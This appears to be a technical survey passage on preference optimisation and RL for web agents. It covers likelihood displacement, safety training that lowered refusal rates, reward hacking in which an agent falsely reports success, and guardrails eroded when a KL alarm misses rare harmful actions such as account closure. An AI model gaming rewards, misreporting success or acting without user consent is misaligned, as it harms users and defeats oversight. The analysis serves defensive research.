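| Training | Rejected attempts | Average reward (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 63.1 |
| ETO, as tested by Song and colleagues | The agent's lower-scoring attempts | 67.4 |
| DPO, as tested by Shi and colleagues | Repetitive or meaningless | 64.1 |
| DMPO | Repetitive or meaningless | 66.6 |
| ETO, as tested by Shi and colleagues | Repetitive and meaningless ones removed | 69.8 |
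| DMPO | Repetitive and meaningless ones removed | 70.1 |

With the cleaner pairs, DMPO beats ETO by 0.3 points, about as much as repeated runs vary. The two teams' results for ETO differ by 2.4 points, so the details of a run seem to matter more than the choice between these two methods. With the repetitive attempts, DMPO's lead is clearer at 2.5 points, but it shrinks to 0.6 with a different model, Mistral-7B.

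A likely reason is that each extra repeat in an attempt adds another term to the DPO sum, an effect DMPO limits by dividing by length. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, Shi and colleagues found that ordinary DPO's results worsened quickly as the repetitive attempts got longer, while DMPO's held up.

DMPO's reward rose from 66.6 to 70.1 when the repetitive attempts were removed from the training data, which is awkward for a developer who wants to suppress loops. The agent seems to learn more about shopping from plausible failures than from obvious ones. But Shi and colleagues did not count repeated actions after training, so the agent trained on repetitive attempts may have looped less and still bought the wrong items more often.

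### ORPO and a three-stage curriculum

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines imitation and preference learning in one loss and needs no reference policy. The odds of a response are its probability divided by the probability of anything else, P/(1 − P). The loss is

loss = −log P(chosen) − λ log σ(log[odds(chosen)/odds(rejected)])

where λ sets the strength of the preference part. On the address page, with λ = 0.1, the probabilities before training give 1.204 + 0.1 × 0.693 = 1.273. After training, asking has odds of 1 and submitting has odds of about 0.053, which gives 0.693 + 0.1 × 0.051 = 0.698. About nine-tenths of the fall comes from the imitation part, because the chosen action's own probability rose. DPO has no such term and responds only to how the two actions change relative to each other.

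In *From Imitation to Discrimination*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ORPO as the middle stage of a curriculum for web navigation. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks on real websites. The pages are saved copies, so the model predicts the next action on each page but never operates a browser.

In the first stage, the model learned to imitate 590,000 examples. About half were generated automatically, with one model writing an instruction for an element on a page and another having to find the same element. Another 153,000 taught the model when not to act. For these, the researchers changed the instruction so that nothing on the page matched it, and trained the model to answer "None". For example, the instruction might ask for an iPhone 17 where the shop sold only an iPhone 16.

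For ORPO, the imitation-trained model generated five answers to each instruction. The recorded action was the chosen answer. The rejected answer was the wrong one to which the model gave the highest probability, so the pairs targeted the mistakes the model was most likely to make.

The last stage was GRPO on 80,000 harder examples. Each action received 0.1 for a valid format and up to 3 more for the right element and text, but no more than the 0.1 if the element was wrong. The reward was based on whether single actions matched a recording, rather than on whether the agent finished a task in a browser.

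| Stage | All steps | New tasks, familiar sites | New sites, familiar fields | New fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.6% | 53.1% | 45.0% | 45.2% |
| ORPO | 53.2% | 55.5% | 51.0% | 53.1% |
| GRPO | 58.7% | 60.2% | 52.1% | 58.2% |

A step counts as successful if the model picks the right element and performs the right operation on it. ORPO helped most on unfamiliar sites, with a gain of 7.9 points on sites in new fields compared with 2.4 on familiar sites. This is encouraging because the ability to tell similar buttons apart should carry over to new layouts.

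It is less clear that the preference pairs caused the 5.6-point gain. ORPO includes an imitation term, and the researchers ran it for three more passes through the data, so some of the gain may come from extra imitation. Peng, Zhang and colleagues do not report a control run with three more passes of plain imitation, which would have separated the two effects. They also do not report a run that went straight from imitation to GRPO.

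The imitation stage affected the final result. After the same two later stages, the model reached 50.8% with half of the imitation stage and 53.4% with three-quarters of it.

### LPO and clicking in the right place

Location preference optimization (LPO) sounds like another method for learning from pairs, but it uses no pairs. Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LPO*, train the agent with GRPO on a reward for each action, which multiplies two numbers:

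- The distance reward is 1 − d/1000, where d is the distance in pixels between the agent's click and the recorded one. It is 0 if the agent chose the wrong type of action.
- The density reward is the amount of visual detail in the part of the screenshot that the agent clicked, relative to the most detailed part.

The LPO paper describes constructing good and bad actions by hand for DPO as laborious. LPO needs only the coordinates of correct clicks, and it gives partial credit for a near miss, which a simple right-or-wrong rule would not.

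Partial credit can be misleading when a harmful button sits beside the right one. Suppose a "Delete address" link is 50 pixels from "Save". A click on the link earns a distance reward of 0.95, the same as a harmless click on blank space 50 pixels away. The density reward favours the link because it contains more detail than blank space. GRPO would still rank a click on "Save" higher if the two buttons had similar detail. However, a preference pair can mark the deletion as worse than a harmless miss, which these rewards do not do.

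Hu, Xia and colleagues tested LPO with an 8-billion-parameter model on nine live sites from WebVoyager, a set of web tasks. Overall success rose from 48.0% after imitation to 57.6%, compared with 54.1% for the best of three earlier reward rules on the same model. Success fell on two sites, from 65.8% to 56.1% on GitHub and from 41.8% to 38.6% on ESPN. These figures support a reward based on distance, but they are not evidence for preference pairs.

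### Higher success is not a measured fall in bad actions

None of these four studies reports how often a particular bad action occurred before and after training. Song and colleagues come closest, with examples from ScienceWorld in which the trained agent reached high scores in fewer steps. Peng, Zhang and colleagues attribute ORPO's gain to fewer hallucinations, in which the agent chooses a plausible but wrong element, but they don't report the rate of these errors separately. The TGPO study did count redundant steps, and ordinary DPO did no better on that measure than imitation.

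A success score can also hide a bad action. WebShop calculates its reward only when the agent buys something, so an agent that stops to ask which colour of shirt the user wants earns nothing. A purchase that matches most of the request earns most of the reward, so an agent that buys the right shirt in the wrong colour raises the average score, even though the user has paid for something they did not ask for.

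To find out whether training suppressed a fault, a developer has to count it on the same tasks before and after. Rare faults need large samples: distinguishing a drop from 2% of steps to 1% from chance takes roughly 2,300 steps in each count, and more if the faults cluster in a few attempts. The developer should also count how often the agent acts when it should. If the fault is submitting without the user's agreement, for example, an agent that never submits anything would have no faults but would also fail to submit when the user has agreed.

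### Choosing β

Song and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for WebShop and 0.5 for the household simulation ALFWorld, while Shi and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9. The right value varies with the kind of pair, because the effect of β depends on the length of the responses.

Suppose training makes every token of the chosen response 1% more likely and every token of the rejected one 1% less likely. If each response is a whole attempt of 500 tokens, the difference in log ratios is about 10, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.313. If each is a single step of 50 tokens, the difference is about 1, and the loss falls only to 0.644. The same β therefore restrains training less on step-level pairs, because each token's probability has to change about ten times as much to reduce the loss by the same amount.

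This may help explain why the average reward on WebShop fell from 63.1 to 8.3 when Song and colleagues trained an agent on pairs of single actions with β = 0.1. With β = 0.5 and a learning rate one-tenth as high, the reward was 62.8, so training did little harm but brought no improvement. The researchers suspect that the labels were inaccurate, because they judged each action by the final reward. They changed β and the learning rate together, so the result does not show which change prevented the drop. A developer with step-level pairs should probably start with a higher β and a lower learning rate than the published settings for whole attempts.

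### Choosing the reference policy

The reference policy, usually the imitation-trained agent, has to be competent before preference training begins. When Song and colleagues skipped imitation and trained the original model on pairs of its own attempts, its reward on WebShop fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Training it first to imitate its own successful attempts raised the reward to 48.4, and adding preference pairs after that raised it to 51.2. A preference pair shows which of two attempts was better, but if both are poor, the agent learns little about what a good one looks like.

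If the pairs come from a model other than the one being trained, the reference policy may assign very low probability to the chosen actions. Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference policy to imitate the chosen responses. Their advice applies to Verma's web pipeline, which trains a Qwen model on attempts by Claude.

A developer who trains in several rounds also has to decide whether to update the reference policy. ETO replaces it with the latest agent at the start of each round, which lets the agent keep improving but also drift. In the address example, one round changed the odds of asking rather than submitting from 1:1 to 10:1. Three such rounds, each with a new reference policy, would produce odds of 1,000:1, although the loss would look the same in every round. An agent that asks for confirmation that consistently may do so even when the user has already agreed.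 Developers could detect this drift by comparing the agent with the first reference policy after each round.

### Choosing whose attempts supply the pairs

Rejected actions should come from the agent itself where possible, because training on a pair suppresses little if the agent never takes the rejected action. Song and colleagues do this, as do Peng, Zhang and colleagues. The pairs go out of date as the agent changes, so a second round of training needs new attempts from the updated agent.

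The chosen action is harder to obtain. If it always comes from an expert and the rejected one always comes from the agent, the two will also differ in wording and length of reasoning. The agent can then reduce the loss by copying the expert's style without changing which button it clicks. Taking both actions from the agent avoids this, but it works only on pages where the agent sometimes acts well.

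Peng, Zhang and colleagues found that training on a moderate number of examples with "None" as the right answer worked better than training on a large number, which made the model too reluctant to act. They tested imitation data, but the same risk applies to preference pairs that favour stopping or asking.

### Deciding when to stop

The loss is a poor guide to when training should stop. It approaches zero only as the gap between the two actions grows without limit, so it can keep falling long after the agent has learned the preference.

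More rounds of training can also make the agent worse. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, ETO improved the agent in the first two rounds, but performance began to decline after the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second and third left the agent worse than one trained by imitation alone. Song and colleagues think the agent overfitted, because every round used the same tasks and the same expert attempts.

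A safer rule is to save the agent at regular intervals and test each version on tasks that don't appear in any preference pair. The developer can then keep the version with the fewest faults among those whose success rate has not dropped.

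## How preference training can make unlabelled actions more likely

Preference training can make a web agent less likely to take a rejected action and more likely to take a worse one that appears in none of the preference pairs. The DPO loss depends only on how far the probabilities of the chosen and rejected actions have moved from their values under the reference policy. The remaining probability goes to the other actions on the page, and the loss does not control how much each one gets.

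Most of the evidence comes from chat models, where this effect has damaged safety and quality. The evidence on agents is indirect and concerns task success in tool use and mobile apps.

### Two outcomes with the same loss

In the address example, saving the form would also redirect an order, so the agent should ask the user first. The table compares the good outcome of training on that pair with a bad one.

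| Action | Reference policy | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user to confirm (chosen) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Submit now (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Delete the saved address | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Everything else | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DPO loss (β = 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

In the bad outcome, the chosen action's log ratio is ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.405 and the rejected action's is ln(0.02/0.30) = −2.708. The difference is 2.303, the same as in the good outcome, so the loss is the same. But the agent now asks less often than before training and deletes the address eight times as often. Any policy that makes asking ten times as likely as submitting has this loss, even if it asks only 0.1% of the time.

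This can happen because a language model uses the same parameters to produce every action's score, so an update that makes submitting less likely can also make asking less likely and deleting more likely. It could not happen if each action had its own independent score. DPO would then raise the chosen action's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the other scores unchanged. By the time the loss reached 0.585, the probabilities would be about 0.66 for asking, 0.07 for submitting and 0.03 for deleting.

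### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log probability of the chosen responses while the training loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Training on a single prompt with one-word answers was enough to cause displacement. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the words that gained notably were versions of "Yes" with different capitals or spacing. When OLMo-1B, a smaller model, learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained.

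The explanation lies in how a model scores words. It represents each word by a vector, and multiplies that vector by another one that summarises the text so far. DPO shifts the summary in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (2, 1), where the first number measures agreement. The shift is then (1, 1), which changes the scores in these proportions:

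- "No" changes by −2 + 1 = −1.
- "Never" changes by −3 + 0 = −3.
- "Yes" changes by 2 + 1 = +3.

Training makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. Training also adjusts the word vectors, which pushes the probability of "No" up, so that probability falls only when the shift in the summary outweighs this effect.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

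CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the model's summary vectors at each token of the chosen response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. In tests on chat data, groups of pairs with higher scores caused the probability of the chosen responses to fall further, while the lowest-scoring pairs caused it to rise. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

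### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also tried to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another.

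On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both rates fell similarly on the test requests. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain this, because the training aimed only to increase refusals.

When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Training on all the pairs with an imitation term added to the loss also prevented the fall, though refusal rates rose less than with filtering.

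These results are from 2024 and cover only small models giving single replies, but a similar mistake would be easy to make with a web agent. If most of the preference pairs compare two ways of asking for confirmation, training could shift probability from asking to submitting without asking.

### Responses outside the data, and the comparison with PPO

In 2024, Xu and colleagues showed that the policies that minimise PPO's loss are a subset of those that minimise DPO's, as Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) explain in *3D-Properties*. DPO can therefore produce policies that PPO would not, including some that favour responses unlike any in the data. Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on tasks from dialogue to code generation, and PPO did best in every case, but they did not test web agents.

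The address example shows one reason for the difference. PPO applies its KL penalty to actions that the agent samples during training, so the penalty covers deletion if the agent starts deleting addresses. The divergence from the reference policy is 0.22 in the good outcome and 0.73 in the bad one, so PPO's penalty would be more than three times as large for the bad outcome, while DPO's loss is the same for both.

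PPO's advantage still depends on the reward model. The bad outcome is the best policy under a reward that scores deleting 0.25 higher than asking, and the preference pair contains no evidence against that reward. A reward model trained on the same pair could therefore also score deleting higher than asking.

Yan and colleagues object that Xu and colleagues' result describes only where training ends, not how it gets there. They calculate how sensitive the loss is to small changes in each response's probability. When the chosen response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is ten times as sensitive to a change in the rejected response's probability as to the same change in the chosen response's. They argue that training therefore ends up suppressing the rejected response. This also makes the chosen response less likely, because the two often share wording.

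The argument is weaker than it appears because it compares absolute changes in probability, whereas a 1% relative change in either probability has the same effect on the loss. The explanation therefore needs the shared wording.

Yan and colleagues also trained a small network to choose among ten responses, two of which never appeared in a preference pair. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it to those two unpaired responses. The problem was milder when the network already gave both responses in each pair fairly often.

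### What later work adds

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports displacement on test data as well as on the training pairs. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen response's log probability rises slowly before it declines, while the rejected response's falls throughout, so a check early in training could miss the problem.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update on one preference pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, but barely changed the probability of an unrelated response. This helps if the similar responses are also good, but on a web page, an action that the model treats as similar to the chosen one may have a different effect.

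Displacement remains a problem in 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for losses that avoid it, and reports that DPO tends to push the probabilities of both responses in a pair towards zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue and links it to pairs whose responses the model treats as similar.

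In a related problem, over-optimisation, the loss keeps improving while the model's responses get worse. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measured how often a judge preferred a trained chat model's answers to those of the original model. With DPO, this win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped considerably for every model they tried. Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest did not select the best version.

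Their explanation is that DPO needs data on every action that training might come to favour, not just on the good ones. They measure this need with a coverage coefficient, the sum of π(a)²/π_data(a) over all actions, where π(a) is the policy's probability of taking action a and π_data(a) is that action's share of the data. Suppose the recorded actions on the address page are 50% asking, 49.9% submitting and 0.1% deleting. The coefficient is 1/0.5 = 2 for a policy that always asks and 1/0.001 = 1,000 for one that always deletes. The amount of data needed for a guarantee grows with the coefficient, and for DPO the relevant coefficient is the largest one, which belongs to the worst-covered policy.

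Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, which trains several policies on separate parts of the data. It gives each response the lowest probability that any policy assigns, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose three policies assign probabilities of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.03 to a deletion. PEPO starts from 0.03, so the first policy's overestimate does not raise the result. If all three policies make the same mistake, PEPO does not correct it.

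In chat tests, PEPO's best win rate with a Llama model was 76.1%, compared with 69.7% for DPO with an imitation term. PEPO's mathematical guarantee covers only a finite list of prompts and responses, and the tests did not involve agents. PEPO also does not produce a single trained model, so Barla and colleagues consider it unsuitable as an intermediate stage of training. A developer who plans to continue with reinforcement learning would need another method.

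### Whether web agents are especially exposed

Web actions can be nearly identical as text. If the browser software numbers the elements on a page, "click 41" might save the address and "click 42" might delete it. Verma's recipe pairs actions from the same page, so it can produce pairs this similar.

These pairs score high on CHES. If two responses differ only in the last token, the model produces the same summary vectors for both, so H⁺ equals H⁻ and the score is 0, the highest possible when H⁺ and H⁻ have the same magnitude. But a high score does not prove that displacement will follow, because the effects of the shared words on the loss cancel out and the result depends on how the model represents "41", "42" and the other numbers. The responses will also be less similar if each includes its own reasoning.

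Element numbers create another risk because their meaning changes from page to page. "Click 41" may be the chosen action on one page and the rejected action on another. Razin and colleagues' analysis suggests that such conflicts make displacement worse, although a model that reads the pages well may learn to tell the two cases apart.

Displacement that is harmless in a chat can cause problems in a browser. A reader understands "yes" and "Yes" equally well, but browser software may reject a command with a misplaced capital or space. An unintended click on a neighbouring button can have lasting effects.

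*Agentic-DPO* provides the closest evidence from agents. It adds an imitation term to preference training, partly to stop the expert action's probability from falling. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use outside the browser, a model with 2 billion parameters scored 83.4% after imitation on varied formats, 90.9% after preference training with the imitation term, and 72.5% after preference training without it. A second model scored 72.4%, 76.5% and 62.5% in the same three conditions. Displacement could explain why preference training without the imitation term did worse than imitation alone, but these scores measure accuracy, not the probabilities of unlabelled actions.

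Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GUITAR*, used recorded tasks in three mobile apps to compare versions of the agent UI-TARS-7B trained by imitation and by DPO. In two apps, the worst fifth of screens was the same for both versions. In Maps, failures moved from one screen to another, and only a third of the screens in either version's worst fifth were in both. The imitation version had particular trouble with the route map, where it often chose the wrong target, while the DPO version had trouble with the search for a starting point, where it often typed the wrong location. They caution that one pair of models cannot establish that DPO caused the shift.

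None of these studies measured how preference training changed the probabilities of unlabelled actions in a browser. The claim that web agents are especially vulnerable to this effect is therefore an inference from results on chat models and from the form of web actions.

### Tracking probabilities as well as margins

The margin (the difference between the two log ratios) looks equally good in both outcomes of the address example. Logging the chosen action's probability would show that it fell from 0.30 to 0.20 in the bad outcome. The developer should keep taking these measurements throughout training, on both training and held-out pairs.

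The chosen action and a harmful action can both become more likely. For example, a policy that asks with probability 0.40, submits with 0.04 and deletes with 0.40 also has a loss of 0.585. A second useful measure is the total probability of all unlabelled actions, which starts at 0.40 and rises to 0.45 in the good outcome and 0.78 in the bad one. The developer can also track particular harmful actions, such as deletion, on pages where those actions are available.

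These measurements are practical when the response is a short command. When the response includes long reasoning, the probability of any exact wording is tiny, so the developer has to estimate the probability of each action by sampling many responses.

### Adding an imitation term

An imitation term adds λ × −log P(chosen) to the loss, which directly penalises a low probability for the chosen action. With the λ of 0.5 that *Agentic-DPO* uses, the total loss is 0.585 + 0.347 = 0.93 in the good outcome and 0.585 + 0.805 = 1.39 in the bad one, so training would now favour the good outcome.

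The term does not control how the other actions share the remaining probability. If the agent asks with probability 0.50, submits with 0.05 and deletes with 0.40, the total is still 0.93. The term limits deletion only by making asking more likely, which leaves less probability for deletion. It also makes the agent copy the chosen actions more closely, which is a disadvantage if some of them are poor.

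### Filtering near-identical pairs

Razin and colleagues got better results by removing pairs with high CHES scores, but they discarded at least 85% of the data to get the full benefit. For a web agent, such a filter might also remove the pairs that best isolate a decision. If the agent confuses "Save" with the delete button beside it, a pair that compares the two may be the most informative one available.

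Developers should probably start by filtering out pairs whose two actions have the same effect, since these teach the agent little. For close pairs that matter, they can keep the imitation term and add more rejected actions from the same page. For example, if a second pair marks asking as better than deleting, its loss is 0.668 in the good outcome and 0.825 in the bad one, so training on it discourages deletion. This method only addresses the actions that the developer adds.

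### Collecting fresh pairs

Sampling new pairs from the current policy can reveal an action that has become more likely. In the bad outcome, four samples from the address page have an 87% chance of including at least one deletion, compared with 19% under the reference policy. Someone can then label the deletion as worse and include it in the next round of training.

*Agentic-DPO* resamples its rejected actions in each round. Its 9-billion-parameter model needed only one round, while its smallest model benefited from several and then began to overfit. However, resampling does not help with unfamiliar pages, because the method samples only in situations from the expert recordings.

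Preference pairs need to compare meaningfully different actions, as well as use the agent's own responses. Razin and colleagues' models had written both responses in every pair, and their refusal rates still fell.

### Sampling for actions absent from the data

The most direct check is to sample the reference policy and the trained agent many times on the same saved pages, then list the actions that became more frequent but appear in no preference pair. The software only has to record each proposed action, without carrying it out, so the test can't cause harm such as deleting a user's address.

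Detecting a rare action takes many samples. If training raises the rate of deletion from 0.1% to 0.8% of samples, 200 samples from the trained agent have an 80% chance of including at least one deletion. The reference policy will sometimes delete something too, so a single deletion is not proof that training made deletion more likely. A developer can use a first set of samples to find suspicious actions and a larger second set to compare how often the two policies take them.

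Saved pages also don't cover situations that only the trained agent reaches. An agent that now opens the address book more often may start making mistakes there, even if its behaviour on the original form looks fine. So the developer also needs to run full attempts on a copy of the site and compare all changes to the stored data with what the user requested.

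## Combining preference training with reinforcement learning

A developer can run preference training before reinforcement learning, after it, or as part of the reward that reinforcement learning maximises. The order matters because a later stage can undo what the model learned in an earlier one.

None of the studies in this section compares the three arrangements on the same web agent. The arguments for each rely on how the methods work and on experiments that test parts of the problem. Only one of those experiments used a browser, and it measured task success and kinds of failure, not unauthorised actions.

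### Before, after or inside

Verma puts preference training between imitation and reinforcement learning. Preference training takes few resources because it needs no browser. It also teaches the agent to avoid harmful actions, so the agent takes fewer of them while exploring. The order also suits the data, because imitation and preference training learn from fixed examples and can therefore use recordings of another model, such as Claude. GRPO cannot treat those recordings as the agent's own attempts, because it compares each token's current probability under the agent with its probability when the agent generated it.

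Reinforcement learning changes which mistakes the agent makes, so preference pairs collected beforehand may mark as rejected actions that the agent no longer takes. If preference training runs last, the pairs can target the agent's current mistakes, and no later stage weakens the effect. However, preference training may lower the success rate that reinforcement learning raised, and any likelihood displacement will go uncorrected. After reinforcement learning, the agent may also act the same way nearly every time, which leaves few pages with both a good and a bad action to pair.

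Developers can also use preferences to train a reward model or correct an existing reward. The preferences then influence the agent throughout reinforcement learning, including when it takes actions absent from the preference pairs. But the agent can learn to exploit any mistake in the reward.

Developers can combine these arrangements. Hu and colleagues sort methods for training graphical agents into offline (mostly DPO), online (mostly GRPO) and hybrids of the two.

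### What the KL penalty does

A KL penalty reduces the agent's average reward by β times its divergence from the reference policy, which for one page is

KL = Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

summed over all actions a. The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β), the same formula from which DPO starts.

Suppose the reference policy closes the user's account with probability 0.0001, and a faulty verifier gives that action a reward of 1 and every other action 0. With β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,026:

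- Closing the account has a weight of 0.0001 × 22,026 = 2.20.
- All the other actions together have a weight of 0.9999.
- The probability of closing the account is 2.20/(2.20 + 0.9999), or about 69%.

With β = 0.2, exp(1/β) is only 148, and the probability is about 1.5%. Doubling β therefore turns an agent that usually closes the account into one that rarely does. More generally, the trained agent chooses a wrongly rewarded action more than half the time once the action's reference probability exceeds about exp(−1/β), which is 0.000045 when β is 0.1.

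The penalty limits useful discoveries in the same way. If reloading the account page to check the stored address also starts with a probability of 0.0001 and rightly earns the only reward, a β of 0.2 limits its probability to 1.5%.

The penalty can favour short cheats over a whole attempt. Suppose the reference policy falsely reports success straight away in one attempt in 1,000, and completes the task by an unusual but honest route in one in a million. If both earn a reward of 1, the best policy cheats 1,000 times as often as it takes the honest route, whatever the value of β.

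Monitoring the KL divergence may not reveal such a problem. Verma suggests setting an alarm at about 0.5, as a starting point that developers should adjust. Raising the probability of closing the account from 0.01% to 69% gives a divergence of about 5.7 on that page. But if only one page in a hundred offers the action and nothing else changes, the average across pages is about 0.06, well below the alarm threshold.

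### Which guardrails survive

Verma warns that reinforcement learning can erode guardrails, based on reward hacking in a search agent rather than a comparison of training orders. The KL formula gives the conditions under which this erosion should occur.

Take the address agent after successful preference training. On the form that would also redirect an order, it asks the user with probability 0.50 and submits without asking with probability 0.05. Reinforcement learning then uses this agent as its reference policy, with β = 0.1. The result depends on what the verifier rewards:

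| Reward | Asks the user | Submits without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Only submitting earns 1, because nobody in the simulation answers questions | Under 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Both earn 1, because a simulated user answers | 91% | 9% |
| Only asking earns 1 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

These are the end points of training, which a real run would not reach. A guardrail is safe only if the reward supports it. In the second row, the odds between the two actions remain 10 to 1, but unconfirmed submissions still rise from 5% to 9% because both actions gain probability from actions that earn no reward.

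A stronger penalty is a poor substitute because the agent would learn very little. In the first row, holding unconfirmed submissions to 10% would require a β of about 1.3. At that value, a useful action that starts with a probability of 1% and earns the full reward would reach only 2%.

The reference policy should be the preference-trained agent rather than the earlier imitation-trained one, which asked and submitted equally often. If the developer keeps the earlier agent as the reference and both actions earn a reward of 1, the best policy returns to equal odds, and the penalty would undo the preference training.

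These experiments provide no direct evidence on whether later training erases guardrails, but it does erase other things an agent has learned. In the WebArena-Lite runs by Wei and colleagues, for example, the success rate on the forum fell while the average rose.

### Where the KL penalty stops working

Two theoretical papers from 2024 describe conditions in which a KL penalty gives little protection. In the first, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors in the reward, whose probability falls very quickly with their size, from heavy-tailed ones, where huge errors are still rare but more likely. They prove that with light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

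Suppose, for example, that the reference policy produces a response with a reward error of 1,000 once in a million times. A policy that produces it 1% of the time gains 10 in average reward with a divergence from the reference policy of only 0.08. If an error of 1,000,000 occurs once in a trillion times, producing it 0.01% of the time gains 100 with a divergence of 0.002. The more extreme error adds more reward with less divergence, and in both cases the agent behaves as before almost all the time.

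Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, though they warn that future rewards may differ. A web verifier that awards only 0 or 1 cannot have heavy tails, because its error is at most 1. Heavy tails are more of a concern for rewards without an upper limit, such as one that adds a point for every item the agent checks. A developer can remove this risk by capping the total, but a cap does not prevent failures like the account-closing example, where an error of 1 was enough.

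The second limit comes from the reference policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a reference policy trained to imitate a trusted person. On an unfamiliar page, an imitator that reasons correctly about its uncertainty gives some probability to actions the person would never take, because it cannot rule them out. A KL penalty towards this imitator therefore does little to discourage those actions.

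The paper's remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the person assigns. Suppose three such models put the probability of deleting an address on a new page at 10%, 1% and 0.01%. If deletion wrongly earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.2, reinforcement learning raises the probability of deletion to 85% when it starts from the average of the three, about 3.7%. Starting from the lowest estimate, it raises the probability to only 1.5%, provided that the remaining probability goes to asking for help.

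In the paper's words, the pessimistic rule is "Don't do anything I might never do". It guarantees a penalty at least as strong as one based on the trusted person's own policy. On very unfamiliar pages, however, the models may not agree on any action, so the agent has to keep asking for help. That may be acceptable before an irreversible action but not before every click on a redesigned site. The guarantee also applies to an idealised imitator, which a developer would have to approximate, perhaps with several separately trained agents.

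### WebRL, an early test in a browser

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on the self-hosted WebArena sites without preference pairs. Its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model succeeded on 4.8% of the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks before training, 20.6% after imitation and 42.4% after reinforcement learning. Newer agents do better, but the study is still useful because it tested the KL constraint and a defence against forgetting.

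In each phase of training, the researchers generated new tasks modelled on those the agent had failed. They kept the tasks where a critic estimated the agent's chance of success at between 5% and 75%, then removed unreasonable ones by hand.

A separate 8-billion-parameter model, the outcome reward model, scored each attempt. Its input was the request, the list of actions and the final page's HTML. The attempt received a reward of 1 if the model gave "YES" a higher probability than "NO". On 100 attempts that people had labelled, the model was right 79.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% to 73.3% for three judges based on GPT-4. Because its input did not include earlier pages, it would probably miss many unwanted changes made earlier in the attempt.

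For the update, Qi and colleagues minimised

loss = (β × log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − A)²

where π_ref is the agent from the previous phase and A is the action's advantage. They calculated A as the average of two numbers, the change in the critic's estimate over the step and the final reward minus the estimate before the step. With the critic's estimates from the earlier address example (0.25 at the start, 0.40 with the form open and 0.70 with the address typed in), an agent that stops without saving gets these advantages:

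- Opening the form: 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.05
- Typing the address: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.40) = −0.05
- Stopping early: −0.70

The loss is zero when the log ratio equals A/β. With β = 0.5, the target probability of stopping early is therefore about 25% of its previous value, and the target for opening the form is 90% of its previous value. With β = 0.1, these targets fall to 0.1% and 61%, so a small error in the critic's estimates would have a much larger effect.

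The tests of β are consistent with this. A value of 0.01 hurt performance, which Qi and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Values of 1 or more also hurt performance when the training data left out old attempts, because the agent could barely change, but performance stayed high at larger values when old attempts were included.

Those old attempts came from a replay buffer that stored only successes. Before each phase, the current agent computed the probability of every stored action, and training used those whose tokens had an average probability between 0.5 and 0.95. In the first phase, training on this range gave a success rate of 31.5%, compared with 29.1% for all stored actions, 27.9% for the most probable and 23.0% for the least probable. The gain over training on all stored actions was only about four tasks.

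In the ablations, removing the replay buffer made performance worsen over successive phases. Replacing the KL-constrained update with imitation also hurt performance, and removing both components left the agent below its starting level. The comparison with imitation does not isolate the effect of the KL constraint, though, because imitation also discards failed attempts, which the full method learns from.

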